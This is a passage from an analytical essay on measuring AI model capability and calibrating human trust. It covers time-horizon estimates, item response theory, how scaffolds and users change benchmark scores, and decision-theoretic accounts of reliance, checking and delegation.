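If a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.7, its 80% horizon is 8 × (1/0.8 − 1)^(1/0.7), or about 1.1 hours. Its 90% horizon is about 21 minutes. A manager who hears that the model has an eight-hour horizon and expects it to complete four in five eight-hour tasks overestimates its success rate by 30 percentage points.

The estimates are imprecise. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models' results are correlated. If the suite contains unusually hard tasks, all the models tend to do worse.

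The estimated time horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. In one check, METR changed the record of Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because without failures on very easy tasks the fitted curve could be steeper and crossed the 50% line sooner. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. The choice of tasks had an even larger effect on the 50% horizon, which fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that were publicly available. This was mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of those tasks.

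If a horizon reflects a real trait, it should stay about the same when the tasks change. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a revised set of tasks and new testing software, and the new estimates generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals. This supports the latent-trait view, but the intervals are so wide that a horizon could change considerably and still fall within them.

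Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined the assumption that the time a task takes humans measures its difficulty. They estimated each task's difficulty from METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks, and compared it with the human time. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

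Nguyen and Fithian also tested their curves on families of tasks left out of the fitting. On every measure they used, the curves that allowed for the flat stretch predicted success better than a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of time. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities instead of the horizons, the rescaled values were almost identical to METR's original estimates. The ability estimates thus seem more robust than the conversion into hours. Outside software, the conversion can fail altogether. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work in which the time humans needed for a task poorly predicted success at understanding videos and at a broad range of economically useful tasks.

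The two approaches rank models by capability in broadly similar ways. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons.

### Rankings under a change of scaffold

These results mostly concern changes of task. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) also tested changes of scaffold, using eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Ndzomga wanted to save money by running new agents (each a model together with its scaffold) on only some of a benchmark's tasks. The study used one group of agents to choose the tasks and fit the predictions, then tried to predict how other agents would do on the full benchmark.

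In the easier test, the new agent could share a scaffold with agents in the first group. In the harder test, which was possible on seven of the benchmarks, its scaffold was new. The table averages results across benchmarks, using the best method of choosing tasks for each. The last column is the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explained.

| New agent's scaffold | Rank correlation | Variation in scores explained |
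|---|---|---|
| May also appear in the first group | 0.95 | 90% |
| New | 0.92 | 65% |

Agents' scores were much harder to predict with a new scaffold than with a familiar one, but their order was nearly as predictable. Even in the harder test, the predictions put about nine in ten pairs of agents in the right order. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, the predicted scores were less accurate than guessing the average for every agent, but the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

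Suppose a poor scaffold adds 1 to the difficulty of each of the three tasks in the earlier example. Model A's success rates fall from 88%, 50% and 12% to 73%, 27% and 5%, and model B's fall from 73%, 27% and 5% to 50%, 12% and 2%. A forecast of A's average score based on the old scaffold would now be 15 points too high, but a forecast that A would beat B would still be right. The models' order also stays the same under any change that adds the same amount to every model's score or multiplies all the scores by the same positive number.

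Time horizons show a similar pattern. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move models' horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the ratio between any two of them is still correct.

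The order of models can change when a new scaffold affects them unequally. If A relied on notes that the new scaffold discarded, its ability might fall from 1 to −1 while B's stayed at 0, making B the better choice. Ndzomga's experiment showed that tasks chosen with the old scaffolds could still put agents with a new one in nearly the same order as the full benchmark did. It does not rule out a change in order between scaffolds, because it did not compare the rankings of the same models in an old scaffold and a new one. It also covered few scaffolds. Every benchmark had only two, except Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents at a computer's command line.

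### Profiles with several abilities

Ho and colleagues reduce each model's capability profile to a single number for simplicity, but say that one number cannot capture everything a model can do. Their prediction errors follow a pattern. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham in which two components explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first was close to general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weaker vision and mathematics.

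Epoch AI now publishes separate capability figures for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that, for mathematics and software engineering, Epoch keeps the benchmarks' estimated difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from that domain's benchmarks alone. A model with a general index of 155 could then have a mathematics index of 160. On a mathematics benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and the same slope as ARC-AGI, the general index predicts a score of 50% and the mathematics index predicts 74%. Someone who relied on the general index would undertrust the model by 24 percentage points on that benchmark.

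Epoch gives a model a domain figure only if the model has informative scores on at least two benchmarks in that domain, so many models have no figure for at least one domain. Epoch also scales every domain to improve at the same overall pace, so the figures can't show whether models have improved faster at mathematics than at programming.

A capability profile may need entries for skills that no existing benchmark measures. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the same update, METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. A user who judged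 these models by their coding would probably expect too much of them on open-ended work like this.

Adding abilities to a profile always makes it fit past scores better, but each ability needs enough data to estimate it. A profile with a separate ability for every task would only repeat the table of scores and could not predict anything about a new task. The right number of abilities is therefore the one that best predicts results on tasks left out of the fitting.

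### How often the chosen model will be right

Suppose a company is choosing between two models to process its invoices, and a ranking places A above B. The ranking would be the same whether A handled 95% of invoices correctly and B 90%, or A 45% and B 40%. The company should choose A in both cases, but it might let A work unsupervised only in the first. In Lee and See's terms, a ranking can improve the resolution of the company's trust without calibrating it. Ndzomga accepts this limit and advises against using the reduced benchmarks for claims about absolute capability.

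Epoch has found that the gap matters in practice. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two at the top of its index.

A defender of the latent-trait view can reply that item response theory predicts success rates as well as rankings. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an index value back into an expected score on each benchmark. What the company lacks is the difficulty of its own tasks in its own set-up, and it can estimate that with a short trial. The formula needs one more term, *d*, for the difficulty that the set-up adds:

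*P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b − d)))*

Suppose the company tries model A on 100 medium tasks inside its own software. The published abilities and difficulties imply 50 successes, but A succeeds on only 27. With a slope of 1, *d* is about 1. The company can then predict that A will succeed on about 73% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones, without testing it on either kind.

This is a good reply as long as the set-up makes every kind of task harder or easier by the same amount. If the company's software lacks a calculator, arithmetic becomes harder but summarising does not, so the company needs a separate trial for each. The Duke harness may be an example, since it greatly raised Opus 4.6's score on TR87 but not on BP35. A single value of *d* could explain both results only if BP35 had been much harder to begin with. The profile depends more on the set-up as more kinds of task need their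 own *d*.

Even an accurate success rate is an average over many tasks, so it can mislead a user who has only one. METR's 50% horizon for GPT-5 was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs also tended to have the same outcome across METR's data. Every run had the same outcome for 83% of the combinations of model and task, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

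How often a user should expect a model to succeed therefore depends on how they use it. Someone who gives GPT-5 a different two-hour software task each week should expect it to succeed about half the time. If they give it the same task every week, there is about a two in three chance that it will succeed nearly every time or fail nearly every time, and they will learn which from the first few attempts.

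## The view that capability belongs to a model in a stated set-up

On the third view, the question "What can this model do?" is incomplete until someone names the set-up. Similarly, nobody can say how fast an engine will go without knowing what vehicle it will drive, since the same engine might take a sports car to 250 km/h and a loaded van to 140. Opus 4.6 can play TR87 inside the Duke harness but not in a plain chat window, and on this view there is no further fact about whether the model itself can play it.

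It would count against this view if evaluators could measure something about a model alone and use it to calculate the model's performance in any scaffold, because the model would then have a capability profile of its own. Engineers can do this with an engine. They measure its power on a test bench, then use a vehicle's weight, gearing and air resistance to calculate how fast the engine will drive it. The dispute is largely about whether performance depends on the model and the set-up in a regular enough way to allow such calculations.

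### Performance as a function of the set-up

The success rate *R(k, s)* puts everything about the set-up into one letter. Written out in full, it is:

*R = f(k, m, h, b, u)*

Here *k* is the task, *m* the model, *h* the scaffold with its built-in instructions, *b* the budget and reasoning effort, and *u* the user, including their wording. A profile of the model alone would depend only on *k* and *m*, so an evaluator has to remove the other three terms. On the elicitation view, the evaluator does this by taking their best values. The evaluator could instead fix them at standard values or average over them.

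Results from CORE-Bench show what fixing and averaging do. This benchmark gives an agent the code and data from a scientific paper and asks it to reproduce the results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, compares the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. These are the scores before the team corrected some grading errors:

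| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | 47% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | 60% |

An evaluator who tested only with CORE-Agent would conclude that Opus 4.1 was the better model, and one who tested only with Claude Code would conclude the opposite. The average across the two scaffolds favours Opus 4.5, at 60%, but nobody using either scaffold would see that success rate. If the scaffolds are weighted by use, Opus 4.5 comes out ahead only when Claude Code accounts for more than a fifth of use, so the ranking depends partly on which software people have chosen. *CORE-Bench Hard*, the team's leaderboard, lists a single run for each score, so chance may explain some of the nine-point differences, but it is very unlikely to explain a gain of 36 points.

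The team had assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely coupled, so one scaffold would be enough to compare all models. It offers two guesses about why this assumption failed. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered a stronger one. If the first guess is right, the weights are adapted to a particular scaffold, and testing the model in any other scaffold is not neutral.

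Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already relies on a theory of what being capable means. Two such theories are that capability is performance with a fixed scaffold and that it is average performance across scaffolds. An evaluator who publishes one number has chosen between them, even without saying so.

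Models also differ in which requests they handle best. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates how useful responses would be to an average user and divides the variation among its sources. The request accounted for 44%, mostly because some requests got more useful responses than others from every model. Differences between the models' averages accounted for only 7%, while the match between model and request accounted for 24%. The remaining 25% was chance variation between responses to the same request. A profile with an entry for each kind of task could capture some of that 24%, but a single score for each model would miss all of it.

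### Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to coding agents. One of their main examples is SWE-bench Pro, whose public set has 731 problems from open-source software. To solve one, an agent must fix a bug or add a feature without breaking anything that already works. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is nearly twice the 4.9-point range among the six leading models in the standard scaffold.

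This comparison is weaker than it looks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues took both figures from a leaderboard kept by Morph, which makes a search tool for coding agents. The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, gives the lower figure a margin of 3.6 points either way. Quesma (2026) lists the higher figure as self-reported. Two other organisations tested the same model and got results between these two figures. One was Augment Code, which sells a competing agent called Auggie (Joobandi, 2026, *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro*). The other was the Center for AI Safety, which used Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line (CAIS, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*).

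| Scaffold for Opus 4.5 | Source of the score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent (standard) | Scale Labs | 45.9% |
| Claude Code | Joobandi | 49.8% |
| Cursor | Joobandi | 50.2% |
| Terminus-2 | CAIS | 51.4% |
| Auggie | Joobandi | 51.8% |
| Claude Code | Self-reported, listed by Quesma | 55.4% |

With Joobandi's figure for Claude Code, the 9.5-point difference shrinks to about 4, which could be mostly chance. The two Claude Code scores also differ from each other by more than that. Evidently, "Opus 4.5 in Claude Code" doesn't fully state the set-up. It leaves out details that can change a score, such as the turn limit and what the agent can access. Scale Labs ran some models with a limit of 50 turns and others with 250. CAIS hid each project's history and blocked access to GitHub, because agents with a command line could otherwise look up the published fix.

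Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, provides stronger evidence. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine leaderboard entries that all use Opus 4.6, with scores from 58.0% to 79.8% and reported margins of error below 3 points. The lowest score came from Claude Code, the developer's own software, which had produced the best result for Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. Evaluators therefore can't remove the effect of the set-up by testing every model in its developer's software.

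### Three readings of one score

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that people read the same score in three incompatible ways. Someone comparing models takes 55.4% as a fact about Opus 4.5. Someone following AI progress takes it as a fact about the benchmark, the share of SWE-bench Pro that AI can now solve. Someone choosing a coding tool takes it as a fact about the agent, which is Opus 4.5 inside Claude Code. They argue that only the reading about the agent is well defined, because the model and harness produce the score together. If a leaderboard replaced 45.9% with 55.4%, the first reader would think the model had improved and the second would see nearly ten points of progress, though only the harness had changed.

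They accept two ways of comparing models. Evaluators can put every model in the same harness, which gives a fair ranking for that harness only. Or they can test several models in several harnesses and report how much of the variation in scores comes from the models, how much from the harnesses and how much from particular pairings. In a small experiment of the second kind, they found that the harness mattered more than the model.

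They limit their claim to long tasks and to models of similar strength. The second limit is important because GPT-4o solved 4.9% of the public problems in Scale Labs' tests, and a harness that added ten points would still leave it far behind Opus 4.5. The share of variation due to harnesses also depends on which harnesses and models the evaluator includes. Adding a deliberately bad harness would raise that share, and adding a very old model would lower it, so the claim that the harness matters more than the model can be true only for a stated set of harnesses and models.

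Sometimes a score doesn't measure the model at all. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results, so the models had almost nothing left to decide. The scoring program also gave invented records the same mark as correct ones. When the researchers left those decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the true ones, eight models scored between 0 and 0.974 out of 1.

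Their rule is that a score can support a claim about a model only if the model makes every decision the benchmark is meant to test. Otherwise, evaluators should change the scaffold or describe the score as the performance of the whole system. The rule therefore allows some claims about models, although even a model that makes every decision does so with some set of tools and under some budget.

### The user as part of the set-up

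Two people can use the same model in the same scaffold and get different results because one of them states the task better. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) gave 100 students the same AI coding platform. The students looked at sample applications, described what they wanted in words, tested what the platform built and asked for changes, but never saw the code. The quality of the final applications correlated with the students' achievement in computer science (0.39) and with their writing skill (0.29), which separately account for about 15% and 8% of the variation. A single success rate for the platform would have been too high for some students and too low for others. These are correlations, however, and some of the advantage may have come from noticing faults during testing rather than from describing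 the task.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) isolated the effect of wording by using a model to translate Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, while keeping the meaning roughly the same. They then gave the translations to 34 models. Responses mostly didn't repeat spelling mistakes, but they did reflect weak organisation and vocabulary. Each one-point improvement in an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the response by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. Moving from the worst level to the best on one aspect would therefore add at most about 0.4 points. The study scored only the first response, so a user might recover the loss by clarifying the request, though this would take time.

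*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a way to separate a user's skill from what a model can do. It defines capability as the targets a system can reach within limits on work and input, and assistance as a change to the input that makes a target easier to reach. Under these definitions, a programmer who specifies every button assists the system without changing its capability. This is a sensible way to assign credit, but a user cannot learn from it what to expect. A programmer who expects 80% success from a coding tool and a beginner who expects 40% could both be right, because they give it different amounts of assistance.

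In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about alignment, which they take to include whether a system helps people clarify requests and check answers. They describe two medical systems built on the same model. One answers a question about a drug interaction immediately, while the other first asks about the patient's history, medications and allergies. No test of the model alone could distinguish the two systems.

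Their pilot study tested three models with four sets of instructions on 15 medical, legal and technical questions, producing 180 transcripts. Two coders rated each transcript from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user check the answer, without knowing which instructions the model had received. The table gives the average ratings for the 12 questions that left out something important, with no special instructions and with instructions to support checking.

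| Model | No special instructions | Instructions to support checking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

The average change was a gain of about 0.28, which is not representative of any of the three models. The result for Claude is clear, but the variation in Llama's ratings across the four sets of instructions was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's score doesn't show that it can't help users check its answers, because the paper includes an illustrative conversation in which GPT-4o, under instructions of the same kind, gives its confidence, its assumptions and ways to verify the advice. The pilot measured what the models did under particular instructions, and no users took part.

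Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a larger user study that would keep the model fixed and vary only the interaction. Each participant would use four versions in random order: one that answers directly, one that asks for missing information first, one that proposes a plan and waits for approval, and one that adds its uncertainty and ways to check the answer. The tasks would involve needs the user hadn't mentioned, such as a dietary restriction when planning a trip. The researchers would record whether the result met those needs, who noticed and corrected mistakes, and whether users' confidence matched how often the system was right. If the model alone determined the outcome, all four versions should do about equally well. The study could also show that the same person overtrusts one version and undertrusts another.

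### Whether conditional facts are enough

Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the objection that if every deployment is unique, evaluators cannot make the comparisons researchers need. A stronger version is that if a different prompt, budget or user makes a different set-up, every result applies only to the conditions that produced it, and nobody can say anything general about a model's capability.

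A defender can reply that a conditional statement can still be objectively true. A car's stopping distance is a matter of fact, even though it depends on the car's speed, its tyres and the road surface. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend stating the conditions in claims about models, replacing "this model is aligned" with a statement of how the model scored under a particular scaffold in a particular context.

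Conditional statements can also be general. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of test questions with similar conditions, such as task type and required answer format. Evaluators could group scaffolds in the same way. The statement "This model can use a fact from early in a conversation if the scaffold keeps the full history" covers many scaffolds, including ones nobody has built yet.

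However, people need forecasts for set-ups that nobody has tested, and a list of facts about performance in particular set-ups doesn't supply them. Ten models, 20 scaffolds, six effort settings and five budgets make 6,000 set-ups, and differences between users add more. Connecting a model to a company's own documents creates another, as does updating the software. To forecast performance in their own set-up, people have to extend results from tested ones, and knowing that performance depends on the set-up doesn't show them how.

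The CORE-Bench results show how wrong a simple forecast can be. Suppose a user knows that Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent and wants to predict its score in Claude Code. The user assumes that the score will change by the same amount as another model's score did between the two scaffolds.

| Model used for the forecast | Change from CORE-Agent to Claude Code | Forecast for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
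| Opus 4.1 | −9 points | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | +13 points | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | +18 points | 60% |

The actual score was 78%, so the user would have undertrusted Opus 4.5 in Claude Code by 18 to 45 points. The item response theory formula, with a term for the difficulty of the set-up, gives almost the same forecasts.

Forecasts across many agents do better than forecasts for a single case, as Ndzomga's did with new scaffolds. To predict a single case well, a forecaster needs to know which tested set-ups resemble the new one in the ways that affect performance. Zhang, Xu and colleagues list measuring the difference between two harnesses as an unsolved problem. Engineers can predict the speed of an unbuilt vehicle because they know how power, weight and air resistance combine. Without a comparable rule for models and scaffolds, a user with an untested set-up has to try it on their own tasks or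 accept a wide range of possible success rates.

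## The view that users should be calibrated to outputs and decisions, not to a profile

Someone who asks a chatbot for a route through a maze can check the answer by tracing it, without knowing how good the model is at mazes. If the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, it is right, whatever prompt, scaffold or budget produced it. On the fourth view, people should treat all of a model's work this way. They need to decide whether to accept a particular output, and a capability profile is at best a rough guide to that decision.

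Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give an example in which people benefit from a mostly inaccurate AI because they can check its answers. The AI sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people see at once whether it is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, accepts the AI's correct answers and classifies the remaining images unaided, which raises Avery's accuracy to 82% (10% plus 80% of the remaining 90%). Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55% in the same way. Both would have missed this gain if they had ignored the AI because of its low overall accuracy, as a capability profile would have led them to do.

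Few tasks are this easy to check. Fok and Weld reviewed studies in which an AI explained its advice, and found that explanations clearly helped people do better than either they or the AI did alone only when people could use them to verify the answer. An explanation of a forecast that a defendant will reoffend doesn't let people verify the forecast. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) replies that an explanation can also help indirectly, if some kinds of explanation accompany correct answers more often than other kinds do. A user who cannot verify an output still has to decide under uncertainty, so this view needs a standard for deciding well.

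### Reliance compared with a rational user's

Researchers often call reliance appropriate when a person accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. Fok and Weld object that this definition makes appropriate reliance depend on luck. Suppose a bank receives two identical loan applications and an AI predicts that both applicants will repay, but only one does. By the usual definition, the bank was right to follow the AI in one case and wrong in the other, though nobody could have told the cases apart. Fok and Weld propose that people should accept the AI's answer when they can expect it to do better than they would.

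*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns a similar idea into a measurement by comparing a real user with an imaginary rational one. The rational user sees the same case, the real user's first answer and the AI's answer, knows how often each answer is right in such cases, and picks the one with the higher expected payoff. A user's *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which they choose the AI's answer.

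Suppose a clerk and an AI both judge whether expense claims are valid, and they disagree on 100 claims, so exactly one of them is right each time. Each correct decision is worth €10. Sixty of the claims are routine, and the AI is right on 80% of those. The other 40 involve unusual rules, and the AI is right on 30% of those.

| Who decides, and how | AI answers accepted | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
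| Clerk who always keeps their own answer | 0 | €400 |
| Clerk who always accepts the AI's answer | 100 | €600 |
| Rational user | 60 routine | €760 |
| Rational user who has to accept 70 | 60 routine, 10 unusual | €720 |
| Actual clerk | 50 routine, 20 unusual | €620 |

The *rational baseline* is €600, the most that anyone can expect without looking at individual claims. The *rational benchmark* is €760, so combining the two sets of answers well is worth up to €160. The actual clerk falls €140 short of the benchmark, and Guo and colleagues split such a shortfall in two:

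*reliance loss = (760 − 720) / 160 = 25%*

*discrimination loss = (720 − 620) / 160 = 62.5%*

Reliance loss comes from accepting too many or too few of the AI's answers, and discrimination loss comes from accepting the wrong ones. The clerk accepted 70 answers when the rational user would accept 60, but this overreliance costs only €40. Failing to tell good answers from bad costs €100. A clerk who knew only the AI's exact average accuracy on these claims (60%) would accept every answer and earn €600. The actual clerk earns €20 more with only a rough sense of which claims the AI gets wrong.

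Real data can show the same pattern. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues re-analysed the results and found that participants did overrely, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

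Signals attached to single outputs may help users tell right answers from wrong ones, which the clerk could not do. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw how uncertain a model was about its whole answer looked at outside sources less often when the answer was right than when it was wrong.

A model's score may also be the wrong measure for someone who only wants help. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of an AI's answers on their own from their value when combined with what the person already knows. An AI that always gives the answer its user would have given adds nothing, even if its score is high.

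### The profile inside the benchmark

The decision-theoretic account still needs a profile, however. The rational user in the example has to know that the AI is right on 80% of routine claims and 30% of unusual ones, which is a capability profile with two entries. These entries describe only one model in one set-up, on claims where it disagrees with one clerk. If a new scaffold raised the AI's accuracy on unusual claims to 80%, the rational user would accept all 100 answers, and a clerk who still accepted 70 would underrely. The account therefore requires success rates for the user's own set-up, but not a profile that holds in every set-up.

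A researcher can estimate these rates from an experiment's records, but the participants often have no way to know them. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that found fault with people's choices. Only 10 gave participants, in at least one condition, enough information for a perfectly rational person to find the best choice. In most of the others, the researchers faulted participants for not knowing something they hadn't been told.

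Users may not learn the rates from experience either. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* models a person who supervises a machine's advice on high-stakes choices and learns whether the machine was right only if they act. A doctor who decides against a biopsy, for example, gets no such feedback. In some conditions, the model predicts that the doctor will never find out whether the machine is better than they are and will keep overruling it. In others, the doctor may wrongly conclude that it is better. People who judge outputs one at a time may therefore not learn what to expect of the next one.

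### Deciding before any output exists

Someone deciding whether to give a coding agent an afternoon's work has no output to inspect yet. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code. New users let it act without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupted it more when something looked unusual. Users can replace some advance judgement by watching the work, but they still have to decide whether to start. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people were much more likely to delegate a decision if they believed the AI would get it right.

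Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, describe how a rational person would decide whether to delegate before knowing which problem will come up. The person would weigh the results of delegating against those of not delegating, across all the problems they might face.

In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it closed and get nothing. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. She could instead let Bob decide, who has the advantage of learning one of the two values that the box does not contain. If Bob valued the contents as Alice does, she would average about 2.33 by delegating. But he overvalues them by 4 half the time and undervalues them by 3 the other half, so her average falls to about 1.92. She should keep the decision, even though Bob would sometimes have saved her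 from the −5.

Alice would be willing to delegate every possible decision to Bob only if she had what Herrmann and colleagues call *total trust* in him. Whenever she learned that Bob expected something to be worth at least a certain amount, she would have to expect it to be worth at least that much too. Delegating one kind of task requires much less, since Bob's results only have to be better than hers on average. A user can therefore delegate sensibly without a full capability profile, but they need to estimate how well the model will do on the tasks they plan to give it.

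A defender of the fourth view can answer that people may delegate first and check afterwards. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, agree that tasks with easily verified results, such as mathematical proofs, allow "trustless" delegation, but they say open-ended research needs either a trusted agent or expensive supervision. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) shows mathematically that a person can limit the risk of accepting a false claim by questioning a model and checking the details it gives, without assuming that the model is honest. How often the person accepts true claims still depends on how reliably the model responds. Good checks can therefore make an unfamiliar model safe to consult, but people can't use them to predict whether consulting it will be worth the time.

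Checking also costs something. Suppose an output is right with probability *p*, an error that slips through costs *L*, and a check that catches every error costs *c*. Checking is worthwhile when:

*c < (1 − p)L*

If a check costs €2 and an error costs €50, the user should check whenever the output is less than 96% likely to be right. They only need to know whether *p* is above or below 96%. If the model's success rate ranges from 70% to 90% across set-ups, they should check in all of them, but if the range is 90% to 99%, they need to know more about their own set-up. A quarter of the participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said they varied their checking with the consequences of an error, which is roughly consistent with the formula.

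Some checks are not worth making, even when errors are likely. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) put language models in the user's position, deciding in 74 scenarios whether to pay for a test of an imperfect partner. Skipping the test was best in 32. In 17, none of the available tests would have helped even if they were free, because no result would have changed what to do next.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, suggest starting with a quick test, such as checking whether the model gives the same answer several times. The user accepts outputs that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and runs a thorough check only on those in between. On mathematics and sequential decision tasks, this was about as reliable as checking everything thoroughly, with far fewer thorough checks. The method works best if the quick test's scores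 match the chance that an output is right, so the user needs calibrated expectations of the test instead of the model.

Checking everything may be impossible at scale. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose developers nearly doubled their output of code changes with AI. The number of changes per reviewer also doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the lighter review may have been reasonable, although reversals reflect only the faults that somebody noticed. Reviewers who can't read everything carefully have to choose what to read, and to do that they need some expectation of where the errors will be.

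Users can also check the wrong thing. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) points out that an AI may find the right figure in a company's accounts, which an investor can easily confirm, and then give investment advice that doesn't take the figure into account.

### Benk and Sokol's argument about open-ended problems

Benk and Sokol (2026) make a different case against profiles in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because, as it correctly states, that path is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust matched the tool's accuracy, but this doesn't settle whether taking the path was a good decision.

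On this view, calibrating trust requires someone or something that can judge whether an output is correct. For example, a hiker can use a map to check which path is shorter, but has no way to check which one will end without an injury.

Calibration also requires a reference point that stays fixed. Here Benk and Sokol discuss changes in the user, not in the scaffold or budget. An AI can change a person's beliefs and goals during a conversation, which also changes the standard for judging its help. Researchers can also create a reference point by accident. *CRiDiT* (2026), a program that tries to correct users' trust as they work, classified every user as undertrusting before the first exchange because its separate measures of the system's trustworthiness and the user's trust were mismatched.

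Finally, calibration takes the decision as given, with known goals and options. If the only question is whether the hiker should follow the tool, nobody asks whether the hiker should wait for the fog to clear or turn back.

These conditions hold in what the statistician Leonard Savage called a *small world*, where a person can list everything that might happen and what would follow from each choice. In a *large world*, that list is incomplete. *Decision Flexibility* (2013) illustrates the difference with a clairvoyant who can tell a gambler how the next coin will land, but not whether to bet on horses instead. Savage thought the mathematics of expected payoffs applied only to small worlds.

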